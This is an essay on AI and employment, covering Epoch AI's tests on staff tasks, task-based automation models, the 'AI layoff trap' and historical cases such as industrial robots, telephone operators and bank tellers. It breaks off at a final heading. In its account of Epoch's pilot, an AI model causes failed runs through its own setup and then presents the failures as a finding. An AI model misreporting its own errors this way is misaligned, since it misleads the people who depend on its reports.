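Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a test closer to real work, giving models its own staff's regular tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

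Hong and colleagues still counted every task as failed, because they would have rejected or sent back work of that quality from a colleague. The missing 35 percent often included the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who didn't know how to run the experiment might have believed it.

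In November 2026 Hong repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This is better evidence about jobs than a test that gives models finished briefs, since the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. But it comes from one small research organisation, whose staff were judging whether software could replace them. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that work. If testers remove tasks once a model masters them, models will keep failing the rest of the test even as they take over more of the work.

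### Hinton and the radiologists

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016: "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), radiologists are in greater demand than before, and some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

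Hinton was largely right about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. They spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. AI has become part of radiologists' work, though the number of products doesn't prove that software reads every kind of scan better than a doctor.

Hinton wrongly judged the need for radiologists by the task of reading scans alone. Radiologists also check scans against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the findings to other people and sign the report. Hinton added that there were already plenty of radiologists, which assumed that demand for scans would stay about the same, but an ageing population needed more scans. If medical students had followed his advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

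One profession can't show that other jobs will survive, and an AI system that could also do the remaining tasks would be a different case. But it does show that a forecast about employment needs evidence about the rest of the job and about demand. In 1965, Herbert Simon, another Nobel laureate, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do by then, rather than about how their abilities would affect employment.

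### What employers and forecasters expect

Surveys of executives are a natural source because employers know more than computer scientists do about whom they intend to hire. Executives can report last year's headcount accurately, but to say how much AI changed it, they have to guess what the company would have done without AI. Their plans are even harder to interpret because competing firms may base them on expectations that can't all be met. For example, ten firms may each plan to keep all their staff because they expect AI to help them take customers from the others.

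We also can't work out how many jobs AI has destroyed by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to it. Suppose a firm hires 200 people in a boom, loses sales, buys an AI system and dismisses 200 people. Its managers may prefer to talk about the AI system, since investors like modernisation better than falling sales. Another firm might not mention AI, to avoid a dispute with its staff. Layoff announcements also miss employers who stop replacing people who leave, which would hurt young applicants most. The announcements are still useful for finding firms to study.

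Experts who warn about AI and jobs often make weaker claims than the headlines suggest. In July 2026 Stanford University's digital economy lab published an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories included executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The four-sentence letter says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards.

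The letter's many eminent signatures are good evidence that economists take the risk seriously. But it gives no probability or number of jobs, which probably made it easier to sign, and it doesn't record the views of people who disagreed. It supports preparing for large job losses without predicting them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, Chicago Booth Review reports. He has a commercial reason to make AI sound powerful, although telling voters that they may lose their jobs to it also invites regulation. He sees Anthropic's models before the public does, which gives his technical expectations some weight, but this access is much less useful for predicting how quickly other companies will reorganise or what dismissed workers will do next.

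An invented example shows how much the second question matters. In a labour force of 100 people, 4 are unemployed and 16 have entry-level white-collar jobs. If half of those jobs disappear and nobody finds other work, unemployment rises to 12 percent. If half of those who lose their jobs find other work, it rises to 8 percent, which is below Amodei's range. Unemployment would reach 20 percent only if many people outside entry-level office work also lost their jobs.

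## Economic theory of when automation reduces employment

What dismissed workers do next depends on how much work remains for people once machines take over part of it. Economists disagree about how much AI will leave, but many start from the same model, which treats production as a list of tasks and compares the cost of having a person or a machine do each one.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

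Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this task model in several papers, including *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In the model, automation has two opposite effects on demand for labour. It lowers demand when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). It raises demand when it makes goods cheaper and people buy more, because producers then need more workers for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage over machines also raise demand for labour.

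In the simplest version every task receives the same share of spending, so that

total pay = share of tasks done by people × output

Automation reduces the share of tasks done by workers and raises output. Total pay falls if that share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows, unless enough new tasks appear.

Suppose people do 60 percent of all tasks and machines take over a tenth of those, leaving people with 54 percent. Output must then grow by 11 percent to keep total pay the same. If the machines cost half as much as the workers they replace, output grows by only about 4 percent, and total pay falls by about 6 percent. For total pay to stay the same, the machines would have to cost roughly a sixth as much as the workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry about what they call "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills, which are just cheap enough to replace people but barely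 lower costs.

A fall in the demand for labour can reduce wages instead of employment. Lower wages also slow further automation, because employers have less reason to replace workers with machines. The model doesn't predict how fast new tasks will arrive, and it assumes that people are better than machines at them. That assumption was safe for tractors, but it would be weaker for an AI system that could learn the new tasks as quickly as people.

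### A hundred workers and a cheaper product

For a single industry, the size of the productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product. Machines take over 30 percent of the labour in each unit at negligible cost, and the price falls by 30 percent. Sales rise to 100 × 0.7^(−e) units, each of which needs 0.7 times as much labour as before:

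employment = 0.7 × 100 × 0.7^(−e) = 100 × 0.7^(1−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 204 | 143 |

The example assumes that labour is the only cost, that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, and that wages, customers' incomes and the elasticity stay the same. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by 15 percent, and employment shrinks unless the elasticity is above about 2.2. If the owners keep the saving and leave the price unchanged, 30 workers lose their jobs whatever the elasticity.

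A constant elasticity also becomes less plausible as price cuts get larger. If machines took over 90 percent of the labour, an elasticity of 2 would imply 1,000 workers making 10,000 units, and few products would sell a hundred times as much just because they were cheap. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers the possibility that people eventually have enough of a product and won't buy more at any price. An industry could therefore add workers in the early stages of automation and shed them later.

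Employment in the whole economy need not fall even when it falls in the automated industry. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 16 percent less on the product. If they spend the difference on things that people make at the same wage, it pays for 16 jobs elsewhere, as many as the industry lost. Likewise, with an elasticity of 2, customers pay for the industry's 43 extra jobs by spending less on other industries. Total employment therefore depends less on the elasticity of one product than on whether people still make the things that customers buy with the money they save.

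In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano reports that Imas expects much of this spending to go to teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance, where customers pay partly for human involvement. Garicano thinks this is only part of the answer, because it offers little to office workers, engineers and middle managers.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

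The example of the 100 workers assumes that a firm can buy labour in separate pieces. In *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides, David Autor (2026) asks whether economists can keep treating AI as something that automates or creates tasks, or need a richer concept of a job. In *Messy Jobs*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that judgement, coordination and responsibility bind the tasks in many jobs together.

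*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) presents a formal model in which AI's effect on a job depends on how much it costs to separate one task from the rest. If the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes over the task and leaves a narrower job. In a strong bundle, where the cost is high, AI helps with the task but a person still provides the whole service.

Suppose AI could do three hours of a claims handler's eight-hour day for almost nothing, but passing cases between the handler and the AI took four hours of the handler's time. The insurer would leave the job as it is. If better software cut that to half an hour, the same work would take the handler 5.5 hours, and 69 people could do what 100 did before.

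Garicano gives several reasons why separating tasks can be expensive. Customers' needs can be unpredictable, and a routine call about a fault may turn out to involve a serious problem with the account. Doing one task can also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. If AI drafts a document that a person signs, it may be hard to tell which of them made a mistake, and banks and regulators want somebody to answer for it. Managers also settle disputes that contracts don't cover, such as when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day.

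His best example is accounting. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.6 million of them and projects 5 percent growth through 2034. It projects a 6 percent fall in jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose tasks are easier to separate. Of these figures, only the current number of accountants is an observed outcome.

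Employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. Garicano concludes that online booking took over the weak part of the job and left the remaining agents with the strong part. But average earnings would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had simply left.

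A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it doesn't determine how many people the occupation needs. If every accountant can serve twice as many clients with AI, half of them become unnecessary unless demand doubles, so employment still depends on the elasticity of demand.

The bundles may also weaken. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes Garicano's "autonomy threshold", above which AI takes over completely. AI is already crossing it for single tasks that are easy to check, such as drafting a routine contract clause, while the jobs of nurses and shop managers are mostly still below it. According to a Princeton summary of Garicano's work, the protection fails if coordination costs fall, because only "shells of jobs" remain, more people can do them, and the extra pay for doing the whole job collapses.

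This could happen suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over several neighbouring steps in a row. If AI can do steps one, two, four and five but not three, a person has to do step three and hand the work back. Once AI can do step three, even if much less well than a person, it may be cheaper to leave the whole chain to AI.

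Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can save a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. For example, a senior auditor might still sign the accounts after the firm has stopped hiring the juniors who prepared them.

Garicano states that AI will not produce mass unemployment in rich economies that can fund the transition. His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that exposure to AI overstates job losses as long as handovers are expensive and the law requires a responsible person. Legislators could change the law, and one responsible person might sign for the work of many machines.

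### If AI could do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies a world in which none of these protections lasts. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of valuable work given enough compute (processing capacity), and he assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though his results are not favourable to AI.

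He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which is valuable but doesn't have to expand for growth to continue. Bottleneck work probably includes food, energy, logistics and science. His possible examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

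Before AGI, machines and people need one another, so more machines can make each worker more valuable. Afterwards, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. Leaving supplementary work aside, the long-run equations are

output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

where A is the output from one unit of compute. More compute raises output but no longer raises wages. In an invented economy where A is 1 and all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, this happens:

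| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

In the last row, everybody could still have a job at the same real wage as in the first row, but wages would be 1 percent of national income and nearly all the rest would go to the owners of compute. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate the work. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, better technology raises wages, but output grows faster than wages and the labour share still tends to zero.

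Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He gives 10^54 as a possible figure for computers in the distant future. The comparison with brains is a poor guide to wages, because a machine may need far less capacity than a brain to do a particular job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

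Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would be no lower than before AGI. If it were lower, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. In a competitive market, employers would therefore have to pay workers as a group at least as much as before.

The guarantee holds only relative to an economy with no compute, not today's economy. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid them for both. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails when other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help expand their supply. Many individuals can also lose even if the total does not fall. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a group's wages drop abruptly when AI learns the last of the group's tasks, whereas the adjustment is gradual if compute is the scarce factor.

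Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a more pessimistic result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Restrepo cites as complementary work. In their model, automation proceeds from simpler tasks to more complex ones. If enough complex tasks always remain unautomated, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human work has a limit, wages collapse when automation reaches it, and they can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. This is compatible with Restrepo's result because the collapse is from the high wages people earn while they are still indispensable, whereas his guarantee is relative to a world without computers.

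When a country buys its AI from abroad, much of the income from it may also go abroad. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an imported input and finds that displaced workers' real wages may fall when AI is cheap, and may fall again if a supplier with market power raises its price.

### No jobs, or jobs at low relative pay

None of this implies a world without jobs. The usual reason is comparative advantage, which Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, illustrates with an AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. The AI gives up ten hours' worth of human coding for every hour's worth of human care it provides. A person gives up only one hour of coding to provide the same care, so it makes sense to leave the care to people.

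Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but the pay may be too low to live on. Leontief's horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something too, but their work didn't cover the cost of feeding them. Restrepo's model contains no minimum wage, welfare benefits or cost of living. If the compute needed to replace a worker became cheap enough, the wage could fall below all three, causing joblessness as people stopped working or employers stopped hiring.

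Less work can also mean shorter hours rather than fewer jobs. The economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), points out that people could have a shorter week, more holidays or a longer retirement. If 100 people work five days a week and the economy needs 40 percent less labour, either 40 of them can lose their jobs or all of them can work three days, for a total of 300 days in both cases. But a three-day week at the old daily rate pays only 60 percent of the old wage, so daily pay would have to rise by two-thirds to keep weekly pay the same. Productivity growth could finance that, provided workers receive enough of the gain.

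These models therefore support the third step of the argument for new money (that wages will stop giving most people an income) more than the second (that new work will not replace the old). In Restrepo's model, nearly everyone might be employed while wages made up a negligible share of national income.

### The AI Layoff Trap

In the models so far, somebody always buys what the machines produce. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) drop that assumption in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all the firms in the sector. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate even when all of them would earn more if none did.

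The loss of spending per automated task is

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the sector, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. If N firms divide the sector's sales equally, each bears only ℓ/N of the loss it causes.

Suppose a worker is paid 100 for a task that AI can do for 60, workers spend 80 percent of their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover a quarter of their lost pay. Automating the task saves 40 and reduces spending in the sector by 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60. If only one of ten firms automates, it saves 40 and loses 6 in sales, its tenth of the lost spending, for a gain of 34. If all ten do it, each saves 40 but loses 60. A firm that held back would still lose sales because of the others' layoffs and would save nothing, so each firm does better by automating even if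 it understands the problem. The writer John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises here Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on.

In the fuller version, each additional task costs more to automate than the last, with the cost rising at a rate k. Firms then automate only some tasks, but the share they automate is still higher than the share that would maximise their joint profit. The excess is ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k, which grows with the number of competitors, N. Falling wages reduce the excess, but only by making the remaining workers poorer.

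A basic income doesn't change a firm's decision in this model, because people receive the same amount whether or not it automates. A tax on profits doesn't either, since it takes the same proportion of whatever the firm earns. A tax of 54 per automated task would change the decision, by charging each firm for the losses it imposes on the other nine. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, the campaigner Scott Santens (2026) accepts the argument for the tax but not the conclusion about basic income. Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying their conclusion to every design of basic income. Payments aimed at displaced workers would shrink the problem by raising η.

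The conclusion depends on the numbers. If AI cost 10 instead of 60, each firm in the example would save 90 and lose 60 when all of them automated, so profits would rise, though workers would still lose. Since the price of AI is falling quickly, the case in which both firms and workers lose may be temporary.

The value of λ is a bigger difficulty. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but people who lose such jobs spend very little of their income on business software, so λ for a single industry like that is close to zero and the trap nearly disappears. λ is high for the whole economy, but then the other incomes must also be counted. The 60 that a firm pays for AI goes to suppliers, who spend or invest it, and the saving of 40 goes to customers or owners.

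Responding to an earlier scenario of economic collapse by the firm Citrini Research, Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is somebody's income. Owners consume some of it and save the rest, which finances investment such as data centres. Falling prices also let customers buy more. Falk and Tsoukalas partly address this argument by allowing owners to spend some of their profits in the sector, and find that this narrows the excess without removing it. But they still leave out most of what AI suppliers do with their revenue, so their claim that a model with many sectors would make the problem worse is doubtful.

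But Albrecht's accounting doesn't rule out a slump. If owners try to save more than firms want to invest, total income can fall until saving matches investment. Imas accepts that demand could collapse if income moved from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who already have nearly all they want. The risk of a slump depends on how much owners spend, how much firms invest, and how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

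Falk and Tsoukalas have become slightly more cautious too. In their March 2026 abstract, they wrote that only an automation tax could eliminate the excess. In the version Ganz quoted in August, they had dropped "only" and limited the model to a "transitioning economy", though they still wrote that the other remedies could not eliminate the excess. As a test, they propose checking whether profits shrink during mass layoffs, but they acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

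Central banks can also fight a shortage of spending by lowering interest rates, though this doesn't make a worker cheaper than a machine. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the US Federal Reserve, argued that AI's productivity gains leave room for lower rates without inflation. But MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* quotes Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warning that the bank's usual tools may not cure unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

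## What earlier machines and computers did to employment

Economists have partly measured whether new work replaces old work fast enough, using the record of several earlier machines. Most of these studies compare places or industries where a machine arrived early with similar ones where it arrived late or not at all.

### Industrial robots in American towns

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association that surveys robot suppliers every year, defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and that people can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This definition excludes conveyor belts. Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers, and car makers were by far the largest users.

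Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020, *Robots and Jobs*) studied how these robots affected 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its mix of industries. A zone full of car factories scored high. An industry might both buy robots and cut staff because it was struggling, so Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on which industries had adopted robots in Europe, where firms were ahead in robotics.

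One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate (the share of its population with a job) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot, although Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a robot does the work of only three people. Just over a third of the lost jobs were in factories. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost business because factory workers had less to spend.

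The national effect is smaller than the local one because people in other zones gain from cheaper cars and from the profits. Using a model of trade between zones to account for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent. They advise more caution about these figures than about the local ones because the model depends on several assumptions, such as a 30 percent cost saving from each use of robots.

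A loss of 400,000 jobs is serious for the towns concerned but tiny compared with a forecast that machines will take half of all jobs. The local effect of Chinese imports was about two and a half times as large as that of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that even a quadrupling of the world's stock of robots in a decade, as an aggressive industry forecast predicted, would have lowered the American employment rate by only about one percentage point.

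When they extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages 40 percent larger. They suggest that some jobs returned while pay continued to fall. If so, the employment figures alone understate how much the robots harmed workers.

### Why the results differ between countries

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), which summarises an earlier draft of that paper, also reports a smaller loss for middle-skilled workers.

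The studies probably disagree partly because some compare towns and others compare industries. Suppose a car factory installs robots and lays people off, and the hairdresser across the road then closes. A study of towns counts both losses, whereas a study of industries counts the factory's loss but cannot connect the hairdresser's to the robots.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German regions in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. Between 1994 and 2014, each additional robot meant about 1.7 fewer factory jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing, so total employment hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain was in services that firms buy from other firms, such as information technology, cleaning and security.

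The offset is uncertain, because neither the 1.7 nor the 2.0 is clearly different from zero by the stricter of the two statistical tests that Dauth and colleagues report. Some of the new service jobs may also be old factory jobs with a different employer. If a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, the statistics show a loss in manufacturing and a gain in services. Dauth and colleagues think robots may have encouraged such outsourcing.

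Still, the difference from the United States is large, and German employers' treatment of their existing staff could explain some of it. Workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, usually in a different and better-paid occupation. Where union membership was above the median, this effect was twice as strong and the loss of factory jobs was about a third as large. Dauth and colleagues don't claim that the unions caused this, because the regions may differ in other ways. But robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany, so local shops would have lost fewer customers than in America.

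Exports may also matter. The growth in German service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, which sells much of its output abroad. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* similarly reports that countries with stronger national innovation systems (the institutions that help firms develop and use technology) replace fewer workers with robots and may even add working hours, because higher productivity improves their trade balance. Some of that gain is presumably a loss to foreign competitors, so not every country could repeat it.

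The German total also does not show how young people adjusted. Factories had reduced employment largely by hiring fewer of them. More young people took service jobs, and more went to university instead of doing an apprenticeship. These young people may well have ended up better off.

### Telephone operators and the dial

Robots spread gradually through many occupations, which makes it hard to track the workers they replaced, but the telephone dial eliminated most of one occupation, often overnight. In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, nearly all young, white, American-born women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard.

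Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change to dialling in nearly 3,000 cities. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore track cities before and after the change and compare them with cities that had not yet changed, allowing for city size.

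When a city converted, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, eliminating nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by women of that group aged 16 to 25. Because turnover among operators was high, the lost openings may have affected 10 to 15 percent of the women in the hardest-hit age groups.

Feigenbaum and Gross linked existing operators' census records across ten years, using family trees to follow women who changed their names on marriage. A decade later, operators over 25 in cities that converted were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than operators elsewhere. Among operators of all ages who still worked, average pay in their new occupations was about 5 percent lower. A government survey from the time traced 78 operators a year after they lost their jobs. Fifty-one were working again, but many had been unemployed in between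 and now earned less.

Women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change. The share of young working women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Typing paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but waitressing paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to become waitresses.

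The result is somewhat imprecise. At the usual 5 percent level of significance, Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite rule out a fall in young women's employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, and they cannot rule out wage changes of up to 10 percent in either direction. But the growth of the other occupations makes a full recovery more believable.

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain this growth, because dial telephones did little to raise productivity. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for young women looking for office work. This worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when employers had little reason to hire.

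### Cash machines and bank tellers

The economist James Bessen made bank tellers the best-known example of an occupation that survived automation. As American banks installed cash machines, the average city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Having fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of city branches by 43 percent. By these figures, there were almost 19 tellers in city branches in 2004 for every 20 in 1988, so the extra branches nearly made up for the smaller staff. Banks probably also opened more branches because American states were lifting restrictions on where they could open them.

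Accounts of this example often leave out what happened next. After about 2010, customers began to bank on their phones, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by roughly a third by the early 2020s. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but phone banking removed most people's reason to visit a branch. Someone studying tellers in 2005 could therefore have measured everything correctly and still wrongly expected the job to last.

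### New job titles since 1940

Tellers and operators could find other jobs partly because new kinds of work kept appearing. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) traced that work through the handbooks that US Census Bureau staff use to classify people's answers about their jobs. When staff keep seeing a job title that fits no existing entry, managers may add it to the index. "Tattooer" was added in the 1950 edition, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

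Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of an index of job titles and excluded new titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. They estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in jobs whose titles had been added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

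That 60 percent is an estimate, because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. The method assumes that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles, so if an occupation has 100,000 workers and 50 titles, 30 of them new, it assigns 60,000 workers to new work. This assumption is crude. In the original records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional.

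A new title also doesn't always mean a new kind of work. Restaurants employed wine waiters long before 2010, but too few for a separate entry. Many new titles describe an old trade with a new speciality, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. Because the Bureau rarely deletes old titles, the index can't show how much work has disappeared. The estimate is good evidence that work keeps changing, but it doesn't prove that each lost job led to a new one.

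Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions lead to new work. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to compare the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did. For example, a patent for an automatic mail-sorting machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers. Patents that resembled what an occupation produces were classed as augmentation, meaning that they could make the work more useful or varied. One such patent was for a method of strengthening fingernails, and "fingernail technician" became a job title in 2000. A patent can belong to both classes.

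New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. To test whether inventions were the cause, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that automation creates its own replacement jobs. Inventors may produce both kinds of technology at once, but nothing guarantees a particular balance between them. The data suggest that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, with no matching increase in the demand created by augmentation, though Autor and colleagues say their measures are too rough to settle this.

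Demand also affects how quickly new kinds of work appear. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations hit by Chinese imports and faster where an ageing or growing population needed more of a service. The quality of new work has also become more uneven. Until 1980, much of it was factory and office work with middling pay. Since then it has mostly been well-paid professional work, while people without a college education have found new work mainly in low-paid personal and health services.

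### What displaced workers lose

Even when new jobs replace all those lost, the people who held the old jobs can end up much poorer. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank in the 1980s. More than five years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over twenty years if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 percent.

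Most of these workers did not lose their jobs to a machine, and the figures apply to people with established jobs, who have more to lose. But Dauth and colleagues found something similar when they followed German factory workers exposed to robots. Average earnings hardly changed, because gains among workers who stayed at their plant offset losses among those who had to leave, who did not easily recover. The two groups had looked much alike beforehand, so education would not have reliably predicted who needed help.

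A minority of workers can therefore be unable to live on their wages even when most people still can. The losses are also much larger when many others are looking for work at the same time, which is a reason to worry about automation that affects many occupations at once.

### When a machine can also do the next job

If AI resembles these earlier machines, the record suggests that total employment will hold up fairly well, new work will be unevenly paid, and much of the harm will fall on older workers in the affected jobs. It also suggests that change may take longer than engineers expect. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

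When automatic switches replaced telephone operators, young women who might have become operators became secretaries instead, because offices had work the switches couldn't do. Welding robots and cash machines were also limited to particular tasks. AI systems, by contrast, already write letters, answer customers and produce software. If they can also learn whatever new work appears, employers may give new tasks to machines from the start.

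Employment depends on whether people or machines do the new tasks. Suppose employment starts at 100, and in each decade machines take over a tenth of the existing jobs while new tasks appear that would need just as many workers. If people do all of the new tasks, employment stays at 100. If machines do 70 percent of them, employment falls to 93 after one decade and about 70 after five, even though new tasks appear at the same rate in both cases.

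We can't estimate from the historical data how large that 70 percent is likely to be. The census index contains only work that people have reported as their job, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure new tasks that go straight to machines. This hardly mattered for most of the period, because few machines could do work they weren't designed for.

The number of occupations affected at once could matter as much as the machines' ability to do new work. About 2 percent of young working women were telephone operators, and most of the other occupations open to them were growing. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that cashiers or customer service workers make up a similar share of the American workforce today. If AI replaced only customer service workers, many could move into office jobs, as young women did in the 1920s. If AI also took over clerical work in the same years, they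 would have to compete with displaced clerks for the remaining jobs.

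## Employment records since generative AI

Unemployment has not been rising so far in the United States, where many people use AI at work. It should be rising if AI were already destroying jobs faster than people could find new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows a rate between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026, and 4.0 percent in November. In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed. Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more unemployed people.

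The average could still hide serious losses in particular groups. Most of the dispute is about people in their early twenties, who may be finding it harder to get a first job in the occupations where AI is most useful.

### The US labour market in autumn 2026

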